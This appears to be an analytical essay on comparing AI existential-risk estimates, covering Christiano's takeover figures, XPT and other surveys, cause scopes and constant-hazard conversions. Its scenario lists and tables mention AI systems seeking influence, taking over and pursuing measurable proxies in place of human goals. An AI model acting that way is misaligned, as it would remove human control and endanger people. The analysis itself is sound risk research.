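Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, suggests that smaller losses might help us understand larger risks, because people can observe them. We can try this with the 2026 survey, which included an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median expert put the probability at 62% and the median superforecaster at 70%, which are 31 and 80 times their respective catastrophe figures for the same date. The superforecasters thought the small disaster more likely than the experts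 did, and the huge one less likely. A small disaster in 2035 would not show which group was right about the huge one. The forecasters mostly expected the smaller event to come from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, which may have little in common with whatever could kill 800 million people.

### Christiano's figures

*Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* reproduces unusually detailed estimates that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, published in 2023. They show how his figures for takeover, mass death and a ruined future relate to one another. By "powerful AI" he meant AI that makes human labour obsolete.

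| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| Humans build AI systems that take over | 15% |
| That doesn't happen, but AI builds smarter AI and a takeover follows later | 7% |
| **Any AI takeover** | **22%** |
| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI, because of a takeover | 11% |
| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI, for other reasons such as more destructive war or terrorism | 9% |
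| **Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI** | **20%** |
| Humanity ruins its future in some other way, such as a permanent dystopia or unwise commitments | 15% |
| **Humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of powerful AI** | **46%** |

Christiano's 46% for a ruined future is the sum of 22% for takeover, 9% for mass death without a takeover and 15% for other failures. He puts the total chance of mass death at 20%, which implies that most people die in about 43% of ruined futures. He added that the figures deserved "0.5 significant figures" and that he might say 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after.

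The forecaster's estimates imply that at least half of AI takeovers would kill most people. Dividing the 11% chance of a takeover that kills most people by the 22% chance of any takeover gives half, but a commenter pointed out that the 11% covers only deaths within ten years of powerful AI, while the 22% has no stated deadline. If there were a further 3% chance of a takeover killing most people after the ten years, the share would be 14% divided by 22%, or about 64%.

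Asked about the deadline, Christiano said that nearly all of his takeover probability fell within the ten years, though his views weren't precise enough to draw the distinction. That narrows the gap but doesn't close it, because people could die long after a takeover. Christiano also used "most" to mean more than half of humanity, so some of the disasters in the 11% would leave billions of survivors. The 50% could therefore be too low or too high for extinction.

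Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave two estimates with a very different ratio on the podcast *Doom Debates* in 2025. According to a listener's written account, he put P(doom) at about 12% and extinction by 2050 at 9% or more. Extinction by 2050 would then make up at least 75% of his P(doom), leaving at most three percentage points for later extinction, dictatorship and every kind of disempowerment. Public lists of P(doom) figures include the 12% but omit the 9%, so the ratio can't be calculated from them.

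The listener thought 75% far too high. Their own figures were 10% for extinction by 2050 and 60% for doom, which makes extinction about 17% of doom. They also argued that Christiano's share must be below 43%, and probably below 30%, since the death of most humans is not always extinction. But 43% isn't a strict limit, because the windows differ. If someone built powerful AI in 2030 and humanity died out in 2045, that would count as extinction by 2050 but fall outside Christiano's ten years. The comparison still suggests a real disagreement between the two men, unless Buterin meant little more than extinction by "doom", which readers can't tell from the two numbers alone.

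Christiano's more recent public remarks don't give enough information to update his ratios. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes him as now seeing "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". The remark sounds more urgent than his 2023 estimates, but it concerns loss of control, not deaths, and gives no probability or date.

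### How likely extinction is after a takeover

Another commenter on Christiano's estimates imagined many people living fairly decent lives in about half of takeovers. That lowered the commenter's estimated chance of everyone dying from about 30% to between 15% and 20%.

The argument that some people would survive rests mainly on the AI systems' motives. The systems might care about people a little, either because they absorbed ordinary morality or because their values are a messy mixture, and even slight care might be enough for some people to survive. The transition might also be slow, so that humans remain useful for a while. Alignment, the effort to give AI systems the goals their developers intend, might succeed only partly, leaving systems that won't kill people but might let them die out.

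The XPT teams, who were debating extinction in general, listed ways people could die without AI systems being hostile to them. AI systems might use up resources that humans need, make the Earth uninhabitable, such as by cooling it, or fight one another and kill people as a side effect. Sceptics on the teams replied that killing everyone would be a huge logistical task, that humans would defend themselves and that AI might look for resources in space instead. The first two replies are about a war that humans could still win or survive, but once AI systems rule permanently, they have as long as they like and people can no longer resist. Human survival then depends mostly on whether the AI systems have any reason to keep humans alive, or any use for the Earth that would kill them.

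*AI Reference Classes* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) estimates both extinction risk and AGI control from reference classes, which are groups of past cases that resemble the one in question. Depending on the cases chosen, the chance of AGI causing human extinction by 2070 ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, with averages of roughly 0.03% to 4%. The estimates for AGI control over the resources that humans now hold range from 5% to 60%, with averages of about 16% to 26%. The control estimates are much higher, but they measure an expected degree of control, so 20% could mean a one-in-five chance of total control or the certainty that AGI controls a fifth of those resources. Dividing the extinction figure by the control figure would therefore not give the chance that a takeover ends in extinction.

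### How far a borrowed ratio can be trusted

Where two groups answered both questions, we can test a borrowed ratio by applying one group's ratio to the other's estimate of the wider outcome and comparing the result with the second group's own estimate of the narrower one. Two of the Forecasting Research Institute's projects allow this. In its debate between people worried about AI and sceptics, the worried group's median for existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20% and the sceptics' was 0.12%. The institute also asked whether more than 60% of humans would die within a five-year period before 2100, and the medians were 32% and 1%. Not every existential catastrophe would meet the second definition, since a collapse could be slow, but the two outcomes are close enough for a test.

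| Borrowed ratio | Wider estimate to convert | Converted figure | Actual figure | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters by 2030, 100 | XPT experts, 0.35% | 0.0035% | 0.02% | 5.7 times too low |
| XPT superforecasters by 2050, 24 | XPT experts, 5% | 0.21% | 1.1% | 5.4 times too low |
| XPT superforecasters by 2100, 5.6 | XPT experts, 12% | 2.1% | 3% | 1.4 times too low |
| Sceptics by 2100, 8.3 | Worried group, 32% | 3.8% | 20% | 5.2 times too low |

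Every conversion gave an extinction estimate that was too low. People who think a catastrophe is likely also tend to think it would be worse, so a ratio taken from less worried people understates the extinction estimates of more worried people. The only conversion that came close used the XPT's longest window, where the two groups had nearly the same ratio. The best ratio for converting a worried author's estimate comes from people who are about as worried.

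The ratio also depends on what causes the disaster. For 2100, the XPT superforecasters put nuclear catastrophe at 4% and nuclear extinction at 0.074%, a ratio of 54. The ratio was 80 for engineered pathogens, which the organisers covered in a separate survey after the tournament, and about 560 for natural ones. AI's ratio of 5.6 is far lower, perhaps because an AI system could keep pursuing survivors, which a virus or a bomb cannot do. A ratio closer to 80 than to 5.6 may suit an estimate that consists largely of AI-assisted plagues.

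Converting in the other direction, from extinction to catastrophe, can give an impossible probability. Evan Hubinger's estimate of extinction within ten years is over 10%. Multiplying it by the superforecasters' ratio of 24 gives a chance of catastrophe above 240%. P(C) cannot exceed 1, so P(E | C) cannot be lower than P(E), and the ratio cannot be higher than 1 / P(E). Hubinger's own ratio must therefore be below 10.

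*AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, first published in 2024 and reposted in 2026, argues that these estimates aren't based on any validated model or method and may be nothing more than guesses. If so, arithmetic on them, such as dividing one by another, cannot produce knowledge about AI. The objection doesn't apply to conversions meant only to predict how a person would have answered a slightly different question. But the test above suggests that such a prediction can be wrong by a factor of five even when the endpoints match.

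## Which causes the estimates count

Two forecasters can use the same outcome and time window and still publish different figures because one of them counts more causes. Someone whose main fear is AI-assisted terrorism might put the chance of catastrophe at 1% from misaligned AI and 10% from AI in general, and either number could appear in a list as that person's P(doom).

Carlsmith uses the narrowest of the common scopes, which covers only misaligned AI that seeks power. A wider scope covers every failure to control AI, including accidents in which the system never tries to gain power. The Future Fund, a grant-making body that offered prizes for work on AI risk, used the phrase "loss of control of AGI". Hadshar derives a figure of 5.8% by 2070 from the fund's published numbers.

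Other scopes include disasters in which AI systems do what someone wants, as can happen when people deliberately misuse AI or when AI helps cause a war or social collapse. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* argues that less powerful systems, including those of 2022, should be considered too, so this scope doesn't depend on AGI.

Humans could also lose influence slowly, with nobody clearly to blame. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, such as an overt AI takeover, with an "accumulative" one, in which smaller disruptions feed into one another until they cross critical thresholds. AI Impacts describes one way this could happen, in which AI intensifies competition and whatever behaviour survives it spreads, even if every competitor dislikes the result. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for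 Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) also classifies gradual and sudden loss of control separately.

The broadest estimates, such as those in the AI Impacts survey, count catastrophes caused by AI advances of any kind. Everyday use of P(doom) is about as broad. For example, the definition in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) doesn't restrict how AI causes the catastrophe.

The table applies these scopes to the main estimates. "Unclear" means that the published wording supports either answer.

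| Estimate and its wording | Misaligned AI seeks power | Other control failures | Misuse | War or collapse that AI helped cause | Slow loss of influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, power-seeking AI | Yes | No | No | No | Only if AI seeks power |
| Ord, "unaligned" AI | Yes | Probably | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Future Fund, "loss of control of AGI" | Yes | Yes | No | No | Probably |
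| Metaculus, AI "failure-mode" | Yes | Yes | Probably not | Unclear | Unclear |
| XPT, AI "will cause" the outcome | Yes | Yes | Probably | Probably | Unclear |
| Forecasting Research Institute's debate, "AI-caused" | Yes | Yes | Probably | Probably | Unclear |
| AI Impacts survey, future AI advances | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The XPT's entries are marked "probably" because of the team explanations that Hadshar quotes. Some forecasters worried that armed forces could rely on AI in their strategic planning and end up in a nuclear war by accident. One team mentioned the use of AI systems well short of AGI in areas that are already dangerous, such as pathogens and nuclear material.

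### Who gets the blame for an engineered pandemic

If a laboratory-made virus killed everyone in 2060, the disaster would satisfy every endpoint and time window in the table above. Whether it counted as an AI catastrophe, a biological one, both or neither would depend on details about its cause that most questions leave out.

Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021) used the broadest published rule in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*. They counted any existential catastrophe that humanity could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently.

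| What happened | Carlsmith | XPT question on AI | XPT question on engineered pathogens | Clarke and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A misaligned AI system designed and released the virus | Yes | Yes | Probably | Yes |
| Terrorists needed an obedient AI system to design it | No | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| Terrorists could have made it anyway, but AI saved them a few months | No | Unclear | Yes | Only if better use of AI would have stopped them |
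| Nobody used AI, but better AI would have produced a cure in time | No | No | Yes | Yes |

The last row resembles a case that a reader raised in the discussion under *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*: a nuclear war in 2050 that a well-aligned AGI would have prevented, had anyone built one. One of the survey's authors replied that they had meant to include such cases, but should have made this clear in the instructions.

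A forecaster who answers separate questions on AI and on pathogens could count the terrorists' virus under both, or leave it out of each on the assumption that it belongs in the other. Something similar may have happened in the XPT. Williams, who wrote up the tournament's results on biological risk, notes that the experts gave pathogens a higher overall risk than the superforecasters did, although the two groups gave similar answers on laboratory escapes and bioweapons. One of her explanations is that the experts were thinking of an AI system releasing a pathogen, which might count as neither a state nor a non-state attack.

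One way to divide the blame is to compare the risk with and without AI. If the yearly risk is *p₀* without some AI capability and *p₁* with it, the share of disasters that would not have happened without AI is

(p₁ − p₀) / p₁.

For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 general forecasters estimated the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median expert gave 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if large language models (LLMs) gained several capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. AI would then account for 1.2 percentage points of the 1.5%, or 80% of the risk. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates that the risk of epidemics caused by lone attackers rises from 0.15% to 1.0% a year, which makes the AI share 85%.

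Those shares apply to epidemics thousands of times smaller than the XPT's catastrophe, and to capabilities the forecasters had to imagine. They may also be too high. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports on a randomised trial of LLM help with laboratory tasks. LLMs helped less than most forecasters had expected, and most of them then slightly lowered their forecasts of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. The trial used models from mid-2025, so it is weak evidence about later ones.

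Even if we knew that AI had caused 80% of epidemics, we wouldn't know which ones. The XPT's organisers had the same problem with laboratory leaks. They planned to ask experts how likely it was that each outbreak came from a laboratory, and to count an outbreak with a 30% chance as 0.3 of an event. Forecasters could count AI-assisted pandemics in the same way, but the method wouldn't work for extinction because nobody would be left to apply it.

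The choice of which causes to count under AI matters much more for some estimates than for others. Ord gave 3.3% for existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics, so counting all of it under AI would raise his 10% for AI to at most 13.3%. The XPT superforecasters gave engineered pathogens a 0.01% chance of causing extinction, which would hardly change their 0.38% for AI. Their 2.13% for AI catastrophe would change more, rising to 2.9% if engineered pathogens (0.8%) were added and to 4.9% if half of their 4% for nuclear catastrophe were added as well. These totals are upper limits, because the forecasters had probably already counted some of those disasters under AI.

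### Bensinger's two questions

In May 2021 Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers are unusually pessimistic about AI, sent about 117 people working on long-term AI risk two questions about the same outcome with different causes. Both asked how likely the value of the future was to be "drastically less than it could have been". The first asked how likely this was because humanity did too little technical research on AI safety, and the second because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them intended.

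Forty-four people answered. The median estimate was 20% and the mean about 30% when the cause was too little research. When the cause was AI systems not doing what their deployers intended, the median was 30% and the mean about 40%.

The respondents' comments explain much of the gap. One respondent gave 26% for too little research and 66% for unintended behaviour, partly because researchers might find a way to make AI safe and the company that builds the most powerful system might not use it. Another gave too little research the higher estimate, 10% against 5%, because a massive research effort might also prevent failures of cooperation between people. The two causes therefore overlap, but neither is wholly part of the other.

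Respondents could interpret even a carefully worded cause in different ways. One answered 50% for unintended behaviour, but included futures in which nobody ever builds AI good enough to give people what they want. On a narrower reading, the same respondent would have answered about 15%.

Bensinger warned that people's views might have affected whether they replied. Respondents might also have been influenced by an online debate in which he had argued for high probabilities, or wanted to please him. His employer, MIRI, was also over-represented. Five of the 27 people who named an affiliation worked there, and their mean estimate for unintended behaviour was 80%. The 22 who named other organisations had a mean of 28% and a median of 26%. MIRI's staff and the 17 people who named no affiliation therefore raised the overall mean a good deal but the median only slightly.

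On the other hand, Bensinger had predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations would give more than 10% to something close to his research question, but only 11 of the 19 respondents who fit that description did. He also suspected that estimates published under people's names run low because pessimists risk sounding like cranks. That can't fully explain his high results, since three earlier anonymous surveys produced lower figures.

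### How researchers divide the risk among scenarios

Clarke and colleagues approached causes from the other direction. In August 2020 they asked 135 AI safety and governance researchers to suppose that AI had led to an existential catastrophe, and to say how likely each of several scenarios was to have been responsible. They received 75 replies. The five named scenarios were:

- A single hostile AI system quickly becomes capable of dominating the world. The survey called this "Superintelligence", after Bostrom's book.
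- Several AI systems learn during training to seek influence, and humans become extinct or lose all control.
- AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about, and humanity permanently loses some of its influence.
- Developments in AI make a war between humans worse, and the war causes the catastrophe.
- Someone misuses AI deliberately, outside such a war.

The median share for each named scenario was between 10% and 12.5%, and for "other scenarios" it was 20%. The researchers disagreed despite the similar medians. For every scenario, at least one respondent gave 70% or more, while 89% of respondents gave 10% or less to at least two scenarios. The median confidence rating was 2 on a scale from 0 to 6, where 0 meant choosing at random.

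The first three scenarios involve misaligned AI, and the median respondent gave them 50% between them. Writing M for a catastrophe through misaligned AI and A for one through any AI cause, a share of this kind converts one scope into the other:

P(A) = P(M) / P(M | A).

Carlsmith's original 5% would become 10% for all AI causes, and his later "more than 10%" would become more than 20%.

But the share has to match the scope of the estimate. Carlsmith required nearly all of humanity to lose power, which fits the first two scenarios better than the third. The mean share for each named scenario was between 15% and 18%, so two of them make up 30–36%, and dividing Carlsmith's 5% by that share gives 14–17%. With the medians, the two make up 20–25%, which gives a result of 20–25%. Depending on the share used, 5% can therefore become anything from 10% to 25% with the same survey. The survey question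 also had no time limit, while Carlsmith's estimate runs only to 2070.

The conversion also assumes that the author divides the risk among causes as the survey's respondents did. Christiano's 2023 figures roughly fit, since takeover accounts for 22 of the 46 percentage points for a ruined future. The figures in a blogger's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, do not fit. The reviewer gave 2.6% for misaligned AI killing or disempowering everyone, and about 8% for people using AI to bring about extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways in the near future. Dividing 2.6% by the survey's 50% predicts a total of 5.2%, but the reviewer's figures add up to about 10.6%. The reviewer called only the 2.6% a P(doom), so comparing it with a figure for all AI causes would understate the reviewer's total by a factor of about four.

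A borrowed share, like a borrowed extinction ratio, can give an impossible result when applied to a pessimist's estimate. Dividing the MIRI respondents' mean of 80% by a share of 50% gives 160%. People that worried about misaligned AI must think it accounts for most of the risk from AI, so a 50% share is too low for them.

### When probabilities for separate causes add up

The reviewer's two figures can simply be added because the second covers only "other ways", which makes the outcomes disjoint: they cannot both happen. The general rule for two outcomes is

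P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B).

Adding the probabilities without subtracting the overlap counts the overlap twice. The terrorists' virus creates an overlap if a forecaster includes it under both AI and pathogens. Estimates also overlap when two separate disasters can happen within the window. As a commenter on *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* pointed out, a nuclear war could cause a global catastrophe in 2030 and bioengineering could cause another in 2060. Humanity can die out only once, so probabilities of extinction from different causes can be added as long as each possible extinction has exactly one cause.

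If the causes are independent, meaning that one disaster makes another neither more nor less likely, the total is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

If independent risks have small probabilities, the chance that at least one occurs is close to the sum of those probabilities. Two risks of 2% give 3.96% rather than 4%, but two risks of 50% give 75% rather than 100%.

### Adding up the XPT's causes

The XPT's organisers asked for the total risk from all causes as well as for each cause, so we can compare the sum with the answer. These are the superforecasters' medians for 2100:

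| Cause | Catastrophe | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.0018% |
| Other natural causes | 0.05% | 0.0043% |
| **Sum** | **7.98%** | **0.47%** |
| **Total, asked directly** | **9.05%** | **1%** |

Both sums are too low, but double counting would have made them too high. Treating the causes as independent lowers the sum for catastrophe to 7.8%, which widens the gap slightly.

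Part of the gap probably comes from causes that aren't in the table. Ord's figures for the same causes add up to about 13.4%, while his total for all existential risk was one in six, or 16.7%. Both numbers come from one person, so the difference presumably covers dangers outside the table. The superforecasters may have allowed for some of those dangers too.

Medians also don't add up in the way that one person's estimates do. Take three invented forecasters who agree on the total risk but worry about different things:

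| Forecaster | AI | Nuclear weapons | Pathogens | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.2% |
| Second | 0.1% | 1% | 0.1% | 1.2% |
| Third | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 1.2% |
| Median | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.2% |

Each forecaster's estimates are consistent, yet the medians for the causes sum to 0.3%, a quarter of the median total. With other answers, the medians can sum to too much. Means don't have this problem. Here they are 0.4% for each cause, which adds up to the full 1.2%. The medians also summed to too little in a real survey by Clarke and colleagues, where those for the three misalignment scenarios add up to at most 37.5%, but the median respondent gave the three together 50%.

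The pathogen figures also differ from the AI figures in who answered. They come from the survey after the tournament, which 73 superforecasters completed by Williams's count, while the AI figures come from 88. The organisers kept the pathogen questions out of the team discussions for fear that written arguments about engineered pandemics would give someone dangerous ideas. The lack of discussion may not have mattered much. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of argument brought neither the superforecasters nor the experts much closer to the other side's views.

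The gap makes AI's share of the risk uncertain. AI accounts for 81% of the superforecasters' extinction risk if we divide by the sum of their estimates for each cause, but 38% if we divide by the total they gave directly. For catastrophe, the two methods give 27% and 24%. Both are close to the estimate from 468 forecasters in Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series*, who gave a 25% chance that an AI failure would be the cause if a global catastrophe occurred.

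The XPT's shares date from 2022 and may be too low. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing near-term accuracy* checked the tournament's forecasts on 38 questions resolved by mid-2025 and found that both superforecasters and experts had underestimated AI progress.

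## Converting between calendar deadlines

Two estimates that cover the same outcome and causes may still have different deadlines, such as 2070 and 2120. The simplest way to convert them to the same deadline is to assume a constant hazard rate, meaning that the probability of the outcome occurring in a given year, if it has not yet occurred, is the same every year.

### The constant-hazard formula

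Call the hazard rate h. Humanity gets through one year with probability 1 − h and through T years with probability (1 − h)^T, so the chance that the outcome occurs within T years is

p(T) = 1 − (1 − h)^T.

If an author gives a probability p₀ for a window of T₀ years, then 1 − h = (1 − p₀)^(1/T₀), and substituting this into the first line gives

p(T) = 1 − (1 − p₀)^(T/T₀).

Carlsmith's 5% by 2070 covers 49 years from 2021. Assuming a constant annual risk, extending the window to 79 years, ending in 2100, raises the estimate to about 7.9%. Ord's 10% over 100 years becomes about 5.1% over the first 50 years, which end in 2070. The two estimates, which seemed to differ by a factor of two, are therefore almost equal at that date. The match is partly luck, because Ord's figure is a round number and Carlsmith soon raised his own. Carlsmith's later "more than 10%" by 2070 becomes more than about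 16% by 2100.

When the probabilities are small, multiplying by the ratio of the windows gives nearly the same answer (8.1% for Carlsmith by 2100). This shortcut becomes inaccurate for larger probabilities or much longer windows. For example, it would turn 10% in ten years into 110% in 110 years.

The formula also needs a starting date. An estimate "by 2070" covers fewer years as time passes, so a person whose views haven't changed should lower it slightly every year. At a constant hazard, Carlsmith's 5% from 2021 would be 4.5% in 2026. An estimate for "the next ten years" doesn't need this adjustment, because its deadline moves forward each year.

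### Forecasters who gave several dates

We can check the formula against the answers of people who gave estimates for 2030, 2050 and 2100. The table compares each group's answers for 2030 and 2050 with the values that a constant hazard would imply from its median for 2100. The last two rows use the Forecasting Research Institute's spring 2026 survey. "Catastrophe" again means the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years.

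| Forecast | By 2100 | By 2050, formula | By 2050, actual | By 2030, formula | By 2030, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters, extinction | 0.38% | 0.14% | 0.03% | 0.04% | 0.0001% |
| XPT experts, extinction | 3% | 1.1% | 1.1% | 0.31% | 0.02% |
| XPT superforecasters, catastrophe | 2.13% | 0.77% | 0.73% | 0.22% | 0.01% |
| XPT experts, catastrophe | 12% | 4.5% | 5% | 1.3% | 0.35% |
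| 2026 superforecasters, catastrophe | 2.4% | 0.78% | 0.88% | 0.13% | 0.1% |
| 2026 experts, catastrophe | 5% | 1.6% | 2% | 0.28% | 0.3% |

The formula is least accurate for the superforecasters' extinction estimates. Its figure is more than four times too high for 2050 and about 390 times too high for 2030. Their answers imply a yearly extinction risk of about one in 8 million until 2030, one in 67,000 between 2030 and 2050, and one in 14,000 after that.

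The risk rises like this because most of it falls around and after the arrival of advanced AI. A forecaster who expects no dangerous system before 2040 will see almost no risk before then, however high their figure for 2100. Hadshar reports that one of the two core issues in the XPT teams' debates was whether sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in time. Doubters thought that scaling laws, the regular improvement of AI models as developers use more data and computing power, might stop holding. Others pointed out that recent progress had been faster than forecast.

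For 2050, though, the formula comes within about a fifth of the actual answer in every row except the first. For 2030 it fails in all four XPT rows but does well in 2026, when forecasters no longer saw the next few years as much safer than the decades after them. A good fit doesn't show that any individual forecaster believes in a constant hazard, because a group can appear to expect a steady risk when one member expects the danger to peak in the 2030s and another in the 2070s.

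The XPT's follow-up survey, which assumed AGI by 2070, asked about extinction by both 2100 and 2200, so its results can be used to test the formula over a longer period. The superforecasters' median was 1% by 2100 and 3% by 2200, while the experts' was 6% and 7%. If the risk starts in 2022, the formula converts 1% by 2100 into 2.3% by 2200, and 6% into 13%. If it starts in 2070, the results are 4.3% and 24%. The superforecasters' 3% lies between their two converted figures, so a steady risk describes their view fairly well. The experts' 7% is far below both of theirs, so the 23 who answered apparently thought that if AGI had not killed everyone by 2100, it probably never would.

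### The ten-year statements of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and wrote on X that people building AI believe it could kill everyone "by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, replied that Coxon was right. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes Hubinger's post: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade."

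The end of the decade is about four years away, while "the next decade" runs to 2036, about six years later. If the annual risk were constant, Hubinger's 10% in ten years would be about 4% by 2030. Coxon gave no probability in the passages the press quoted.

Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research helped make modern AI possible, discussed the figure on the BBC's *Newsnight* the next day. Asked whether he too put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%, he said that nobody knows how to estimate it but that "a 10% chance seems not an unreasonable estimate" (NDTV Profit, *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'*, 2026). When the presenter put his answer back to him without mentioning the decade, he replied "Yes". He also called it "very foolish" to assume that the risk was as low as 1% (NDTV, *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?*).

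If the annual risk stays constant, a 10% risk over ten years becomes about 54% by 2100. Hubinger's figure is a lower limit, so his converted figure would be more than 54%. Neither he nor Hinton has to accept these results, because neither claimed that the risk is the same every year.

Hubinger's own explanation rules out a constant hazard, which would mean a risk of about 1% in the coming year, the same as in 2035. He wrote that "the risk from present models is low" and that his worry is superintelligence arising when AI systems improve themselves, according to Fox LA's *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*. On his account, nearly all of the danger comes once such a system exists. After that, the risk could be very small if people learn to control superintelligence or it turns out to be harmless. It could stay high or grow if people get through the first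 few years without learning to control it.

Hinton's other statements fit a constant hazard poorly too. In 2024 he gave a 10% to 20% chance of extinction within three decades, according to Irish Examiner's *‘Godfather of AI’ shortens odds of the technology wiping out humanity*. At a constant hazard, this is 3.5% to 7% for the first ten years, less than the 10% he found reasonable in 2026. He may have changed his mind about timing. The Chinese site 凤凰网科技's *“AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近，10%概率灭掉人类不是危言耸听* (2026) reports that he once expected the danger in 30 to 50 years, then in 10 to 20, and now thinks it may be ten years away or less. But DoNews' *辛顿回怼黄仁勋：AI灭绝人类的概率，是10%到20%* reports that in a later interview with *The Guardian* he again gave 10% to 20%, over the coming decades. A 10% risk in the first decade, continued at a constant rate, would give 27% over three decades, which is above that range.

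This may be asking too much precision of him. He told *The Guardian* that he was not making a prediction and gave a number only to convey that the risk is serious, since nobody would get into a car with a 10% chance of rolling over. He has also said that anyone who estimates such probabilities is making "a wild guess", according to IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026). Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) makes a similar point about AI companies, where a 10% P(doom) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. Someone who uses 10% that way might well give the same figure for a thirty-year window, so it can't be converted into a hazard rate.

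### Rising and peaked hazards

If the hazard changes over time, each year needs its own rate, and the formula becomes

p(T) = 1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)…(1 − h_T),

where h₁ is the hazard in the first year, h₂ in the second, and so on. The constant-hazard formula is the special case in which all the rates are equal.

The table compares three invented forecasters in 2026 who all put the chance of extinction within ten years at about 10%. The first assumes a constant hazard of about 1.05% a year. The other two expect superintelligence to arrive between 2030 and 2036, and put the hazard at 0.1% a year until 2030 and 1.7% a year during that period. After 2036, the second lowers the hazard to 0.05% a year, because they think humanity will be fairly safe if it survives the arrival. The third sees no reason for the hazard to fall below 1.7%.

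| Hazard | By 2030 | By 2036 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 4.1% | 10% | 22% | 54% |
| Peaks from 2030 to 2036 | 0.4% | 10% | 11% | 13% |
| Rises in 2030 and stays high | 0.4% | 10% | 29% | 70% |

The same ten-year estimate is therefore compatible with anything from 13% to 70% by 2100, and more extreme assumptions would widen the range. Without an assumption about the hazard, a reader can conclude only that the figure for 2100 is at least as high as the figure for 2036.

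Converting a long window to a shorter one is just as uncertain. The second and third forecasters agree about 2030, but applying the constant-hazard formula to their 2100 figures would give 2030 estimates of 0.8% and 6%. A published figure for at least one other date, or a remark about when the author expects the danger, narrows the estimate far more than a better formula would. If neither is available, the next best option is to make the conversion depend on when advanced AI arrives.

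### The adversarial collaboration

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes in detail a debate between AI sceptics and people worried about AI, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023. The debate was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why.

The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts on the subject. The 11 worried participants were all experts. They were recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by other members of the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good. The participants read background material, made forecasts and argued online and on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median worried participant 31.

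The two groups' estimates barely converged. The sceptics' median for existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%, and many participants didn't attribute their changes to the arguments they heard. Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the remaining disagreement, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

The groups' forecasts were much closer for the wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, with a median of 30% among the sceptics and 40% in the worried group. These outcomes included the population halving and people's average rating of their own lives falling below 4 out of 10. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the worried group put most of its probability before 2100, while the sceptics spread theirs more evenly over the thousand years.

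Over a thousand years, the constant-hazard formula gives a higher risk than the worried group's own estimate and a lower risk than the sceptics'. It turns the worried group's 20% by 2100 into about 94%, more than twice their estimate of 40%, even though the 40% covers more outcomes. It turns the sceptics' 0.12% into 1.5%, a twentieth of their 30%. Some of the sceptics' gap arises because the 30% covers a wider set of harms. If we start instead from their 1% chance that more than 60% of humans die within a five-year period before 2100, the formula gives 12%, still less than half of 30%.

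A 30% risk spread evenly over a thousand years would put only 2.7% before 2100. A sceptic could therefore be quite worried about AI in the long run and still give a very low figure for this century. Many sceptics considered their own forecasts worryingly high.

The sceptics did not expect powerful AI to arrive much later than the worried group did. Both groups thought it very likely that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, with medians of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the worried group. So not everyone expects the hazard to rise sharply when advanced AI arrives. Some sceptics argued that AI would also need strong physical abilities to do severe damage, and that a long tail of tasks would still require people. They also tended to assume that the world changes slowly. The worried group started from the many cases in which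 a more intelligent species, such as humans, has driven less intelligent ones extinct. On that view, the danger comes soon after AI overtakes us.

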